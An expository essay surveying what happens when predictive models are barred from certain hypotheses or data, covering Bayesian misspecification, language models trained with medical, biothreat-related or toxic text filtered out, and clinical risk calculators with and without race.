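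These checks show that the failure doesn't depend on one odd setting, but they don't show that it is common. Anyone who plotted these data would probably notice the pile of points at zero. Grünwald and van Ommen write that further study is needed to find out whether similar failures occur in real data. The only real-data test they knew of was in a 2013 thesis by L. Jansen, which used a hybrid of two versions of SafeBayes on several data sets. Ordinary Bayes did somewhat better than the hybrid on most of them. The hybrid also did poorly in Grünwald and van Ommen's own simulation, so they don't regard this as a real test of SafeBayes.

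### A wrong guess and a missing feature

The loss from simpler exclusions can be calculated without a simulation. Jeon and Van Roy use the linear model described earlier to compare an agent that starts with a wrong guess about the coefficients and an agent that must ignore a feature.

In the earlier example with ten features and a noise variance of 0.01, the first agent centres its prior one standard deviation too high for all ten coefficients. The second has the right prior for nine of them but must treat the tenth as zero.

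Jeon and Van Roy's bound limits the first agent's expected loss from its wrong prior to the KL divergence between that prior and the right one. Each coefficient contributes half a nat to the divergence, so this expected loss never exceeds 5 nats in total. The missing feature adds 5 nats per observation, as calculated earlier, or about 5,000 nats after 1,000 observations.

Jeon, Zhu and Van Roy (2021) work out how quickly the effect of a wrong initial guess disappears in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning*. In an example with 100 features, the same noise variance, and a prior centred a distance of 1 from the right place, their bound on the extra loss falls below 0.0001 nats per observation by the 1,600th observation. After that, the bound varies roughly inversely with the square of the number of observations, so ten times as much data makes it about 100 times smaller.

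The loss of 5 nats per observation from excluding the feature is an average over the possible values of its coefficient. For a particular coefficient b, the loss is b²/(2 × 0.01). If b is half its typical size, the loss is 1.25 nats, and if b is zero, the loss is zero. Designers with a good estimate of b can therefore calculate the loss for their own case instead of using the average.

Excluding the feature does more contained damage than excluding the noise pattern. Because the features are independent, the second agent still learns the other nine coefficients correctly in the long run, and its forecasts lack only what the tenth feature would have added. In Grünwald and van Ommen's example, the damage spreads to the curve, even though the agent was free to get the curve right. It is therefore risky to judge an exclusion by whether the barred subject seems relevant to the question, because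 what matters is whether the agent can improve its fit by distorting its answer to that question.

### Tests of predictively oriented rules

McLatchie and colleagues illustrated their predictively oriented rule, which scores the averaged forecast, with simulated data from four sources. The agent could use only bell curves with a variance of 1, which included one of the sources and excluded the other three. They scored each forecast distribution by how closely it resembled the data, instead of by log loss. The new rule behaved much like the corresponding Gibbs posterior when the truth was permitted. When the truth was excluded, the new rule still gave reasonable forecasts, while the Gibbs posterior concentrated on a single bell curve.

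McLatchie and colleagues interpret each weight as the share of the data that a hypothesis explains best. Suppose half the measurements come from a bell curve centred on −2 and half from one centred on 2. Ordinary Bayes settles on the permitted curve centred on 0, the average of the measurements. It predicts that 38% of measurements will fall within half a unit of 0, but only 6% do. The new rule would put about half the weight near each true centre, however much data there was. They argue that scientists already think about uncertainty this way. For instance, measurements of the universe's expansion disagree with the rate the standard cosmological model predicts, and collecting more of the same measurements would not make cosmologists surer of that model.

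The rule might also help with Grünwald and van Ommen's problem. It could put half its weight on a flat line with almost no noise and half on a flat line with a noise variance of 1/20, a mixture that describes the data fairly well without any wrong curves. SafeBayes is instead designed to find a rate at which the weight goes to hypotheses that are good individually. A mixture of wrong curves can also achieve a good log loss, so it would take a simulation to find out whether a predictively oriented rule puts its weight on the flat lines with only 100 observations.

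A mixture can't always recover the right curve. In *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, White, Bandy and Portone (2025) give an example in which the truth is a sine wave with noise of standard deviation 0.4. The agent knows the noise level but may use only straight lines. As the number of measurements rose from 15 to 50 to 250, the agent became more certain of a wrong line.

Suppose the measurements are spread evenly over one full wave, from 0 to 2π. The best line starts at a height of 0.95, while the true curve starts at 0. The agent's 95% interval for the starting height extends about 0.40 to each side of its estimate with 15 measurements, and only 0.10 with 250. In the long run, the agent loses 0.61 nats more per measurement than someone who knows the curve.

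An average of straight lines is still straight, so no mixture can follow the wave, but a mixture can make the forecasts less confident. If the agent keeps the best slope and spreads its weight over lines of different heights, it can reduce the extra loss to 0.40 nats. Its 95% range for a new measurement at the start of the wave would then contain about 70% of measurements instead of 33%. In the middle, where the line crosses the curve, the range would be too wide, containing 99.7% of measurements. A mixture that also varied the slope could do better.

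White and colleagues then tried a predictively oriented rule on a polynomial model and on a model of a contaminant spreading through porous ground. Scientists often leave terms out of such models because they lack the knowledge or computing power to include them, and this has the same effect on the forecasts as a deliberate ban. White and colleagues report that the rule can describe the uncertainty better than standard inference does. It is also harder to compute, because it has to score an averaged forecast and each run of a physical model can be slow, so they also studied how approximations affect the results.

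For the contaminant model, they added adjustable correction terms to the equations to represent some of the missing physics. Learning these terms along with the model's other parameters, using the predictively oriented rule, could improve the forecasts' uncertainty and reduce bias in the parameter estimates compared with standard methods. Such corrections rarely remove the whole error, but they can help where reweighting alone can't, as with the straight lines. Letting an agent use a crude model of a forbidden subject could help in the same way.

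## Language models trained without text on a subject

Given the start of a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts its parameters to lower its average log loss. If developers remove medical text from the training data, the resulting increase in the model's log loss on medical text measures how much worse it predicts that text.

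Withholding data on a subject is a weaker restriction than a prior of zero, because the model can still learn the subject if it is later trained on them. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured how quickly that happens. They cut documents about the programming language Rust to 3% of their usual share and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the remaining data. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, against 76% for a model trained on everything. When they continued its training on unfiltered text, it closed half the gap with 2.1% of the data that the other model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch.

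In another experiment, a model read the names of countries' capitals but was never trained to predict them. When it was later trained to do so, it learned the true capitals with a twelfth of the data it needed for a shuffled list. For an untrained model, the two lists were almost equally hard to learn. Withholding data therefore seems to leave the missing hypothesis with something like a small prior that grows as the model learns about other things. The delay in learning gets shorter as general training continues, whereas the penalty on the 0.7 coin delayed the agent by a roughly fixed number of flips.

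### Filtering documents or tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models this small are too weak to test for real dangerous capabilities. Their definition of medicine included symptoms, treatments, physiology and viruses, but not psychology, public health or pregnancy. Of the subjects they wanted to keep, biology was the closest to medicine.

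Document filtering drops every page that a classifier labels as medical. This wastes text, since only about half the tokens on the dropped pages were medical, and it misses medical sentences on other pages. Token filtering handles each token separately. One version, loss masking, lets the model read medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. Another version, removal, also replaces those tokens with a placeholder so the model can't read them.

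To label tokens, Rathi and Radford used an existing model whose internal activity other researchers had broken down into thousands of features, each with a rough meaning. They picked 600 medical features and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They also marked neighbouring tokens that activated at least one of the features, so that the label would cover "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". They then trained a small classifier on these labels, because running the larger model over all the training data would have taken too much compute. The classifier disagreed with the labels about 11% of the time.

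### The cost to medicine and to biology

Rathi and Radford measure how much filtering worsens predictions of medical text by estimating how much less computation a model trained on unfiltered data would have needed to match the filtered model's log loss. For the largest models, they estimate over 7,000 times less with token removal and about 30 times less with document filtering.

These ratios correspond to much smaller differences in log loss, because log loss falls slowly as computation grows. For example, if log loss were proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, a 7,000-fold ratio would mean a log loss about 56% higher, and a 30-fold ratio would mean one about 19% higher.

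Log loss also exaggerates the effect of token filtering. A model that is never trained to predict medical words learns to give them low probability, even if it has picked up some of their meaning from context. Rathi and Radford recognize this problem, at least for loss masking, so they also tested the largest models on exam questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Their scores on other sciences and on non-scientific subjects didn't noticeably fall, though token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology.

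Two likely reasons for the damage to biology are that the classifier removed some biology text by mistake and that medical text itself teaches biology. Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens removed from 3% to 50% in models with 521 million parameters. For the same loss on medicine, token filtering consistently harmed biology less than document filtering did. At least part of the harm from document filtering therefore comes from imprecise filtering, which better classifiers could reduce. The rest would remain even with a perfect classifier.

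The gap on medical text also grew with model size. Marosi and Antal offer an explanation, based on chess. A player in check has to deal with the threat to the king at once, and they trained models to predict moves while withholding some or all of the training signal for these replies. If f is the fraction of the signal they kept, then

odds of a legal reply = f × (odds with the full signal) + (1 − f) × (odds with no signal)

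The odds compare legal replies with moves that leave the king under attack. The formula applies to models that predict the rest of the game equally well. Early in training, the odds for a model with no signal were about 13% of those for the fully trained model, entirely because of what it had learned from other positions. Later, the figure was about 1.4%, because the fully trained model had improved much faster.

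By the same formula, if the filter lets 10% of the signal through, the later figure rises from 1.4% to about 11%. Rathi and Radford warn that models much larger than theirs might learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses. They also found that filtering was only about a tenth as effective when they began it 40% of the way through training.

### A narrower subject and a larger model

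In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and withheld a much narrower subject, biology that might help someone make a weapon. They tested the models' knowledge of it with questions about related but harmless facts. Their strongest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The filtered models trained on the same total amount of text as the unfiltered one, so some of the remaining documents appeared twice in their training.

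Filters like this remove a lot of permitted text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes one that caught 98% of its target, but only 44% of what it flagged belonged to the target. It removed over 8% of the training data, more than twice as much as it needed to.

The standard test of this knowledge has four answers to each question, and always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The unfiltered model scored only about 50%, so O'Brien and colleagues built two harder tests. One left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. For the other, they measured the probability the model gave each answer without showing it the alternatives. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one on both tests, and on the second they scored no better than chance.

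They found no overall decline on general tests, which covered everyday physical reasoning, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside biology. They caution that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the abstract. However, O'Brien and colleagues designed the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them from the abstract. The result therefore shows that the filtered models could read about the subject, but not that they could reason about it as well as a model trained on it.

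Designers might want this arrangement. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give its model access to a database on the withheld subject only for trusted users. But if the aim is to keep the model from ever representing something, as with worries about mind crime, filtering fails once someone gives the model a document that describes it.

### Removing toxic text

Developers have filtered insults and hate speech out of training data for much longer than text about medicine or weapons, with less encouraging results. Longpre and colleagues found in 2023 that removing toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines later attempts to make such a model polite.

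They trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, and added posts from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum, until these made up between 0 and 25% of the total. The more 4chan text a model had seen, the better it identified toxic statements. It also wrote more toxic text itself, at least up to a share of 20%. Li and colleagues then tried several ways of correcting the models. The table gives the average toxicity of their replies to a set of test prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100:

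| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Further training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Further training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering finds the direction in a model's internal activity that is associated with toxic text, and pushes the activity the opposite way while the model writes. Weak steering of the model trained on 4chan text reduced toxicity more than strong steering of the clean model. It also did less harm to general ability, with a log loss on ordinary web text of 2.65 nats, compared with 2.88 for the clean model. The benefit was greatest when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan, and steered models trained on larger shares were more toxic.

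Li and colleagues think a model represents a rare concept less distinctly than a common one. A model has more concepts to represent than it has internal dimensions, so the directions it uses to represent them overlap. In a small artificial example, a pattern's direction overlapped less with others as the pattern became more common. Pushing a model away from a poorly separated concept also pushes it away from unrelated ones.

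Rathi and Radford mostly didn't find the same trouble with medicine. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to tell medical tokens from others. These worked almost as well for filtered models as for unfiltered ones, and the difference shrank as the models grew. They also trained the largest models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

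They explain that a model can spot medical text just by telling what it has trained on from what it hasn't. Toxic text is harder to spot because it mostly uses words that also appear in harmless text. In support of this, they found that small models with token filtering could recognize medical text but were much worse than unfiltered models at telling neurology papers from infectious disease papers.

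O'Brien and colleagues speculate about a different explanation. Scientific facts are precise and appear in a small share of documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of them. Toxicity is a tendency that a model can show without special knowledge. This fits the table, where even the model trained without 4chan text scored 41.4. The two explanations are compatible, and I find both plausible, but nobody seems to have tested them against each other by filtering medicine and toxicity from the same training data.

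A model has to recognize a behavior to avoid it, so removing every example of that behavior from the training text can take away knowledge the model needs. This problem doesn't arise when designers only want the model to be ignorant of a subject, because the model then has no need to recognize it.

### Confidence on a withheld subject

None of these results shows whether a filtered model is calibrated on the subject left out of its training data, because models with the same exam score can differ in calibration. Suppose two models each answer a quarter of four-option medical questions correctly. One assigns every option a probability of 25%, so it is perfectly calibrated, and its log loss is 1.39 nats. The other assigns 70% to its top answer and 10% to each of the rest. It is overconfident, because its top answer is right only 25% of the time, and its log loss is 1.82 nats.

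No one appears to have published a measurement of a language model's calibration on a subject that developers deliberately removed from its training text. Such a measurement would not be hard to make, because O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, and one of their tests already uses the models' probabilities for each answer.

In theory, a model can be calibrated about facts that were absent from its training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) constructs one that declines to answer at the right rate and otherwise spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. If declining is right 20% of the time and there are four possible answers, the remaining 80% is split evenly, so each answer gets 20%. But this requires the right rate of declining and the set of possible answers, and a model trained without any text on a subject may have neither.

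In the sample answers that Rathi and Radford print, a model trained with loss masking attributed botulism in adults to bullying and social media. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, three filtered models, one for each method, discussed low temperatures. They apparently defaulted to the only meaning of "cold" they had learned well, much as the coin agent settles on 80%. The sample answers are fluent and mostly show no sign of doubt.

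The wording of a model's answer may be a poor guide to the probabilities behind it, though. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a model only on Classical Chinese texts and gave it descriptions of 92 real historical events and 92 invented ones. Its perplexity (the exponential of its average log loss per token) was 2.4 times as high for the invented events, a difference in log loss of roughly 0.9 nats per token. Yet the model used phrases such as "not known" in only 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar questions, compared with 8.3% for familiar ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the old texts, in which officials politely claim ignorance before giving a confident answer. They consider the difference between the two rates only suggestive, because it comes from successive stages of one training run.

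The tests covered unfamiliar topics, which is not quite the same as withholding a subject from training. True and false medical statements are both unfamiliar to a model trained without medical text, so a high log loss would show that the topic is unfamiliar but not which statements are true.

*The Magic Correlations* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on accuracy. It finds that strict filtering for educational quality could preserve or improve a model's accuracy while weakening the correlation between its confidence and accuracy. However, the filter selected for quality rather than removing a subject, and this correlation does not measure calibration.

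Marosi and Antal's chess experiments come closest to a direct measurement. A model with 64 million parameters, trained without any signal for replies to check, gave 48% of its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check. The fully trained model gave them 2%. The rules forbid these moves, so their true probability is zero. Shifting the 48% to the other moves would lower the first model's log loss by at least 0.65 nats per position.

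The same model was good at choosing among the legal replies. Its top choice matched the move played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the fully trained model and 30% for a random guess. It kept most of its resolution among legal moves but was badly miscalibrated about whether the next move would be legal. When Marosi and Antal restored the missing signal, under 1% of the data needed to learn the skill from scratch moved a third of the model's probability off moves that ignored the check, without changing its ranking of the legal replies.

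A model of chemical notation failed more severely. In this notation, a digit marks where a ring of atoms closes, and Marosi and Antal never trained the model to predict these digits. The model in effect learned to rule out ring closures, giving the correct digit an average probability of 0.0004 (an average log loss of at least 7.8 nats). After two training steps that included predicting the digits, that probability rose to 0.36. Token filtering may have a similar effect on medical words, since it also leaves the forbidden tokens in the vocabulary and never trains the model to predict them.

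These results involve narrow skills in small models, so they are weak evidence of how a large model would answer a patient. But they show that a model can be confidently wrong where developers have withheld the training signal, even when it has much of the relevant knowledge.

Because developers know which subject they removed, they could correct the model's forecasts on that subject alone. A classifier like Rathi and Radford's could detect medical questions, and a separate program could flatten the model's answer probabilities by raising them to a power, as Wu and Martin do. For the model that was overconfident on the exam questions, a power of zero would give every answer 25%. This would restore calibration without teaching the model any medicine. It wouldn't help the chess model, because the illegal moves would still get much of the probability. Correcting that model would require the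 rule about check, which the developers withheld.

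## Medical risk models that leave out race

Race in medicine is the best-measured case of an exclusion made for ethical reasons. Researchers have often fit a model that predicts an illness from a patient's age, weight, test results and race, then fit it again without race and compared both sets of forecasts with what happened to the patients. The second model can't use any hypothesis in which risk depends on race once the other inputs are known. This kind of calibration measurement is still missing for filtered language models.

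*What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) reports that at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity. By May 2026, medical societies had removed race or ethnicity from equations for lung function, kidney function, heart disease risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies had refused to remove it from their calculators, one for chest surgery and one for bone fractures, because they thought the loss of accuracy would be unfair to underserved patients.

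### Why doctors disagree

Those who want race removed from risk models point to harm its use has already done. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023) write in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* that algorithms using race as a stand-in for biology have led to unjust and harmful treatment. For instance, kidney equations gave Black patients higher estimates of kidney function than White patients with the same blood test result, which could delay treatment or a place on the transplant list. Some critics also object to the example doctors set. One of them, Jones, says in The EDU Ledger's *A New Paper Defends the Use of Race in Medicine* that medical use "provides a precedent for people to think that race is real".

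Defenders of including race reply that removing it can also do harm. In *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022) point out that the same kidney adjustment helped more Black patients get metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors avoid giving to people with weak kidneys. They also cite the developers of a fracture calculator, who argue that accurate forecasts for each group first revealed unequal treatment.

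Lung tests show that whether to include race can depend on the purpose of the forecast. A patient breathes out hard, and the doctor compares the volume of air with the volume expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. From 2005, the main American and European lung societies recommended separate expected values by race. If Black patients have lower readings partly because of pollution or dangerous work, those values treat the damage as normal. The societies now recommend a single equation that gives four racial groups equal weight.

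Adibi and Sadatsafavi show that this equation still contains an assumption about race. For Black adults in a US survey, using it amounts to assuming that harmful exposures caused 62% of the gap between Black and White readings. Suppose the old equations predicted 4.0 litres for a White patient and 3.5 for a Black patient of the same age, sex and height. The new one would predict about 3.8 for the Black patient, so a reading of 3.5 would fall from 100% of the predicted value to 92%. The lower percentage makes a diagnosis more likely, which helps if the patient is ill but could hurt someone applying for a job that requires healthy lungs. A 1978 US workplace rule required racial adjustment to prevent that kind of discrimination.

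### Breast cancer screening

*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* (Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest direct comparisons of a risk model with and without race. The researchers used records of about 3.3 million screening mammograms from 931,186 American women aged 40 to 74. Their model predicts advanced breast cancer from age, family history, past biopsies, body mass index, breast density, and race and ethnicity, and doctors can use it to decide who needs annual screening or extra scans. The researchers refitted the model without race and ethnicity, then divided the number of cancers each version predicted in each racial and ethnic group by the number that occurred.

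When the model included race and ethnicity, this ratio was 1.00 in every group. The table shows the results without them for women screened annually. "Flagged" means the model classified a woman as at intermediate or high risk.

| Group | Expected/observed cancers, without race | Women flagged, with race | Women flagged, without race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 1.28 | 3.4% | 10.2% |
| Black | 0.61 | 58.5% | 24.1% |
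| Hispanic | 0.97 | 16.3% | 13.8% |
| White | 1.08 | 14.5% | 18.9% |
| Other or multiple | 0.82 | 27.9% | 17.0% |

Among Black women who developed advanced cancer, the share flagged fell from 75.3% to 47.5%. Among Asian women who developed it, the share rose from 6.1% to 16.7%.

The ratios of 1.00 are weak evidence of how the model would do with new patients. A logistic regression with a separate term for each group makes the expected and observed totals match in each group, at least in the data used to fit it, and Kerlikowske and colleagues describe testing on held-out data only for a different measure. The 0.61 is better evidence. It is based on 192 cancers among Black women and has a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.70, so new data would probably show a similar gap.

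That other measure was the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random woman who develops cancer above a random woman who doesn't. It fell only from 0.682 to 0.677. Within a single racial group it could hardly change, because the other inputs determine the ranking. Log loss would also show little of the error. Forecasting a risk of 0.051% for Black women when the true rate is 0.083% adds only about 0.00008 nats per screen, because cancer at any one screen is rare.

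Across all women, the model without race remains calibrated because its overestimates and underestimates cancel. The effect of leaving out race appears as lost resolution overall, as it did for the rain forecaster without a barometer, but as miscalibration within each group. Anyone who checks only the overall figures will miss the miscalibration, and relabelling the forecasts group by group to correct it would require using race.

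Much of the drop from 75.3% to 47.5% happened because the model without race flagged far fewer Black women. The model with race flagged another 34% of Black women and caught another 28% of their cancers, so these additional women had a slightly lower cancer rate than Black women overall. They were still at fairly high risk, because Black women in the study had twice the cancer rate of White women. Kerlikowske and colleagues conclude that the model should keep race. They did not measure the harms of more screening, such as false alarms and needless biopsies, which are almost twice as common with annual screening as with screening every two years.

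### When the other inputs mean different things

Leaving out race can also distort what a model learns from its remaining inputs. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) used data on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black, to predict who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. Black participants had a slightly higher rate of the cancer than White participants, but they were less likely to report a family history of it (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know their family history.

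A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by about 74% for White participants and not at all for Black participants. The model without race applied a single estimate of 26% to everyone. It therefore underestimated the effect of family history for White patients and lowered predicted risk too much for Black patients who reported no family history. When Zink and colleagues added race to the model, Black patients made up 74.4% of the half of patients with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1%. The AUC rose only from 0.606 to 0.613.

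Poor records are a plausible explanation, though the data don't prove it. The results held when Zink and colleagues added education, income and insurance to the model, and when they coded family history differently. If poor records are the explanation, better family histories would reduce the need for race in this model.

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) reported less clear-cut results in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*. They studied 4,230 Californian patients who had had surgery for colorectal cancer and predicted whether the cancer would return within three years of the start of follow-up monitoring. They tested every forecast on patients whose data had not been used to fit the model. When the model left out race, the calibration slope for Black patients was 1.51. A slope above 1 means that the forecasts are too close together, too high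 for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk ones. Adding race brought the slope to 1.09, although the 95% intervals for the two slopes overlap.

Adding race also affected groups differently. At a 5% risk cut-off, the share of recurrences the model missed fell from 12.0% to 9.2% for Hispanic patients and from 10.0% to 1.6% for Asian patients, but rose from 3.1% to 7.9% for White patients. False alarms moved in the opposite direction, rising from 64% to 82% for Asian patients. Overall net benefit, which weighs recurrences caught against false alarms, was slightly higher without race (65.4% of the maximum) than with it (64.6%).

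Khor and colleagues also tried giving each group its own weights for every input, which permits the most hypotheses. This model did worse than the simpler ones. For Asian patients the calibration slope fell to about 0.58, meaning the forecasts were much too spread out. The data included only 490 Asian patients, with about 60 recurrences, which was too few to estimate so many weights. Permitting more hypotheses can make forecasts worse, even when one of the added hypotheses is better, if there is too little data to identify it.

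### When including race makes things worse

Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, found an effect in the opposite direction from the breast cancer study. They trained neural networks on 376,211 emergency visits to a Boston hospital to predict which patients the hospital would admit. Adding race lowered sensitivity, the share of admitted patients that the model identified, from 54% to 43% for Black patients and from 49% to 39% for Hispanic patients. Specificity, the share of other patients that the model correctly predicted would go home, rose from 89% to 93% for Black patients and from 90% to 94% for Hispanic patients. Overall accuracy stayed at 77%.

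Recorded rates explain why adding race had opposite effects in the two studies. A model that can use race raises its forecasts for groups with more recorded cases than their other inputs suggest, and lowers them for groups with fewer. Black women had a higher rate of advanced breast cancer, so adding race flagged more of them. The hospital admitted 43% of White patients but 29% of Black and 25% of Hispanic patients, so adding race lowered the forecasts for Black and Hispanic patients.

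But hospital admission, unlike cancer, is a decision by doctors. If White patients were sicker in ways that the data don't record, including race correctly lowered the model's forecasts for other patients. If doctors wrongly sent Black and Hispanic patients home, the model's forecasts reproduce that mistake. Licoppe and colleagues treat the lower sensitivity as a safety risk and advise caution about using race, but their data can't show which explanation is correct.

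Including race can also worsen a model's predictions when the racial categories are poor. Bagchi, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The International IgA Nephropathy Network Prediction Tool Underestimates Disease Progression*, tested two versions of the tool on 316 Indian patients with this kidney disease. The version with race offered only White, Chinese, Japanese or "Other", so every patient had to be entered as "Other". The tool's developers had used no data from South Asian patients, in whom the disease seems to progress faster. Both versions ranked patients well but underestimated their risk of progression, and the version with race underestimated it more.

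Ethnicity could still be useful for predicting the disease. Neither version included the better hypothesis, that Indian patients have their own higher risk, and grouping them under "Other" worked worse than using no category at all. Designers who allow race therefore still have to check which hypotheses about race their categories permit.

### Whether removing the variable removes the information

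Removing race from a model's inputs may not stop it from affecting the forecasts. Adibi and Sadatsafavi note that AI models can identify a patient's race from chest X-rays in which people see no sign of it. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that models can learn race from vital signs alone. A flexible model given such data could infer race even when it isn't an input.

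Designers sometimes openly replace race with another variable. *Exploring the Complexity of Considering Race in the Practice of Medicine* describes the new American heart disease calculator, which has no input for race but can use a patient's zip code to estimate social deprivation. This answers the objection that race is a poor label for social conditions, because the calculator measures those conditions more directly. Whether a substitute recovers the lost accuracy depends on the disease. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) added family history, income, insurance, food security and several body measurements to a diabetes model, but its forecasts were still miscalibrated by race.

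### Manski's argument

The economist Charles Manski argues in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment* (2022) that discarding a predictor can't improve patients' expected outcomes. He compares a doctor who knows a patient's risk given the usual inputs with one who knows the risk given those inputs and race. The second doctor can ignore race and make the same decisions as the first, so the best decisions with race included can't be worse. They are better whenever including race changes which treatment is best for a patient.

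For example, suppose a screening test costs 1, finding the disease is worth 70, and two equally large groups have risks of 1% and 3%. A doctor who can't tell the groups apart estimates a 2% risk for everyone. Screening is then worth 70 × 0.02 − 1 = 0.4 per person, so the doctor screens everyone. A doctor who knows the groups screens only the second, for whom the test is worth 1.1 per person, and the average gain over both groups rises to 0.55. If the risks were 2% and 4%, both doctors would screen everyone, so knowing the group would add nothing.

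Manski concludes that race-free assessment "would harm patients of all races". The proof supports a slightly weaker claim, that no group gains from it and some may lose. In the example, only the low-risk group loses, because its members undergo needless tests. Manski and colleagues write more carefully that algorithms that include race "(weakly) outperform" those that don't.

The argument depends on three assumptions:

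- The risk estimates are accurate, with and without race.
- The doctor tries only to do what is best for patients.
- One patient's care doesn't affect another's.

The first assumption is the most doubtful in practice. It fails for the Indian kidney patients and for the Californian models with too many weights, and it may fail for the Boston admissions. The second fails if a doctor who sees a patient's race on the screen treats that patient worse for other reasons. The third fails when patients compete for something scarce, such as a kidney.

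In reply to objections, Manski argues that a predictor needs only to predict, so it doesn't matter whether race is social or biological, or whether it causes the illness. Doctors already ask about a family history of breast cancer without knowing how much of its predictive value comes from genes and how much from a shared environment. Another objection is that many patients take offence at the use of race. Manski answers that he knows of no research on how many do, or on how many would still object if using race improved their health.

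Manski and colleagues quote a reply from another economist, Briggs, who accepts that the best decisions use every relevant predictor but says that race "is not the same as every other covariate in our arsenal". Briggs adds that race stands in for many other things, most of them probably social, and that doctors apply it within a system that may itself be biased. Briggs is disputing the proof's assumptions, not its logic. Manski asks anyone who favours removing race to explain why the social benefit is greater than the harm to patient care, which requires knowing how large that harm is.

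### Why large errors can cost little

Coots and colleagues estimated the harm for diabetes screening using survey data on about 18,000 American adults. As in the example above, they counted a test as a loss of 1 and a diagnosis as a gain of 70, so screening is worthwhile when a person's risk is above 1/70, or about 1.4%. This is close to the 1.5% that guidelines suggest.

A model that predicted diabetes from only age and body mass index was badly miscalibrated. About 2% of Asian adults with a forecast of 1% had diabetes, as did just under 1.5% of White adults with a forecast of 2%. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) describes two patients whom such a model would misclassify. A 30-year-old Asian person with a forecast of 1.15% and a true risk near 2% should be screened but wouldn't be. A 40-year-old White person with a forecast of 1.9% and a true risk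 of 1.3% would be screened unnecessarily.

If a test costs 100 dollars, the first mistake loses about 40 dollars and the second about 9. For comparison, a person with a 10% risk gains 600 dollars from screening, and both models would screen that person. Most people are far enough from the threshold that race makes no difference to the decision:

| Group | Same decision with and without race | Average gain per person from using race |
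|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.77 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 |
| Hispanic | 96% | about 5 cents |
| Black | 97% | about 4 cents |

The average loss across everyone is about 1.50 dollars. Race changes the decision only for people near the threshold, where the benefits and costs of screening are nearly equal. As with the coin tickets, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so small and moderate errors cause very little loss.

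This small loss is compatible with Manski's theorem, under which the loss can't be negative. Coots and colleagues suggest that a good reason to avoid race, such as keeping patients' trust, could outweigh a loss of this size, though $1.50 a person adds up to $1.5 million for every million people.

*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) later found the same pattern for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. At least 95% of people would get the same recommendation with or without race. Using race increased the total benefit by about 0.5% for the heart disease model, 1.1% for lung cancer and 4.5% for breast cancer. These figures assume that the existing models with race are accurate. Coots and colleagues made the race-free forecasts by averaging those models' forecasts across races, so the study measures the harm of removing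 race if Manski's first assumption holds, but doesn't test that assumption.

The result changes when treatment is scarce. If only the half of Americans at highest risk could be screened for diabetes, the threshold would rise to about 6%, where screening is clearly worthwhile. Giving the test to someone with a 5% risk instead of someone with an 8% risk would then lose 210 dollars. In the later study, limiting statins to the quarter of people at highest risk raised the benefit of using race for Black patients to about 80 units per 10,000 people. One unit is the value of treating one person who has the disease. Without rationing, no group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 people from using race for any of the three diseases.

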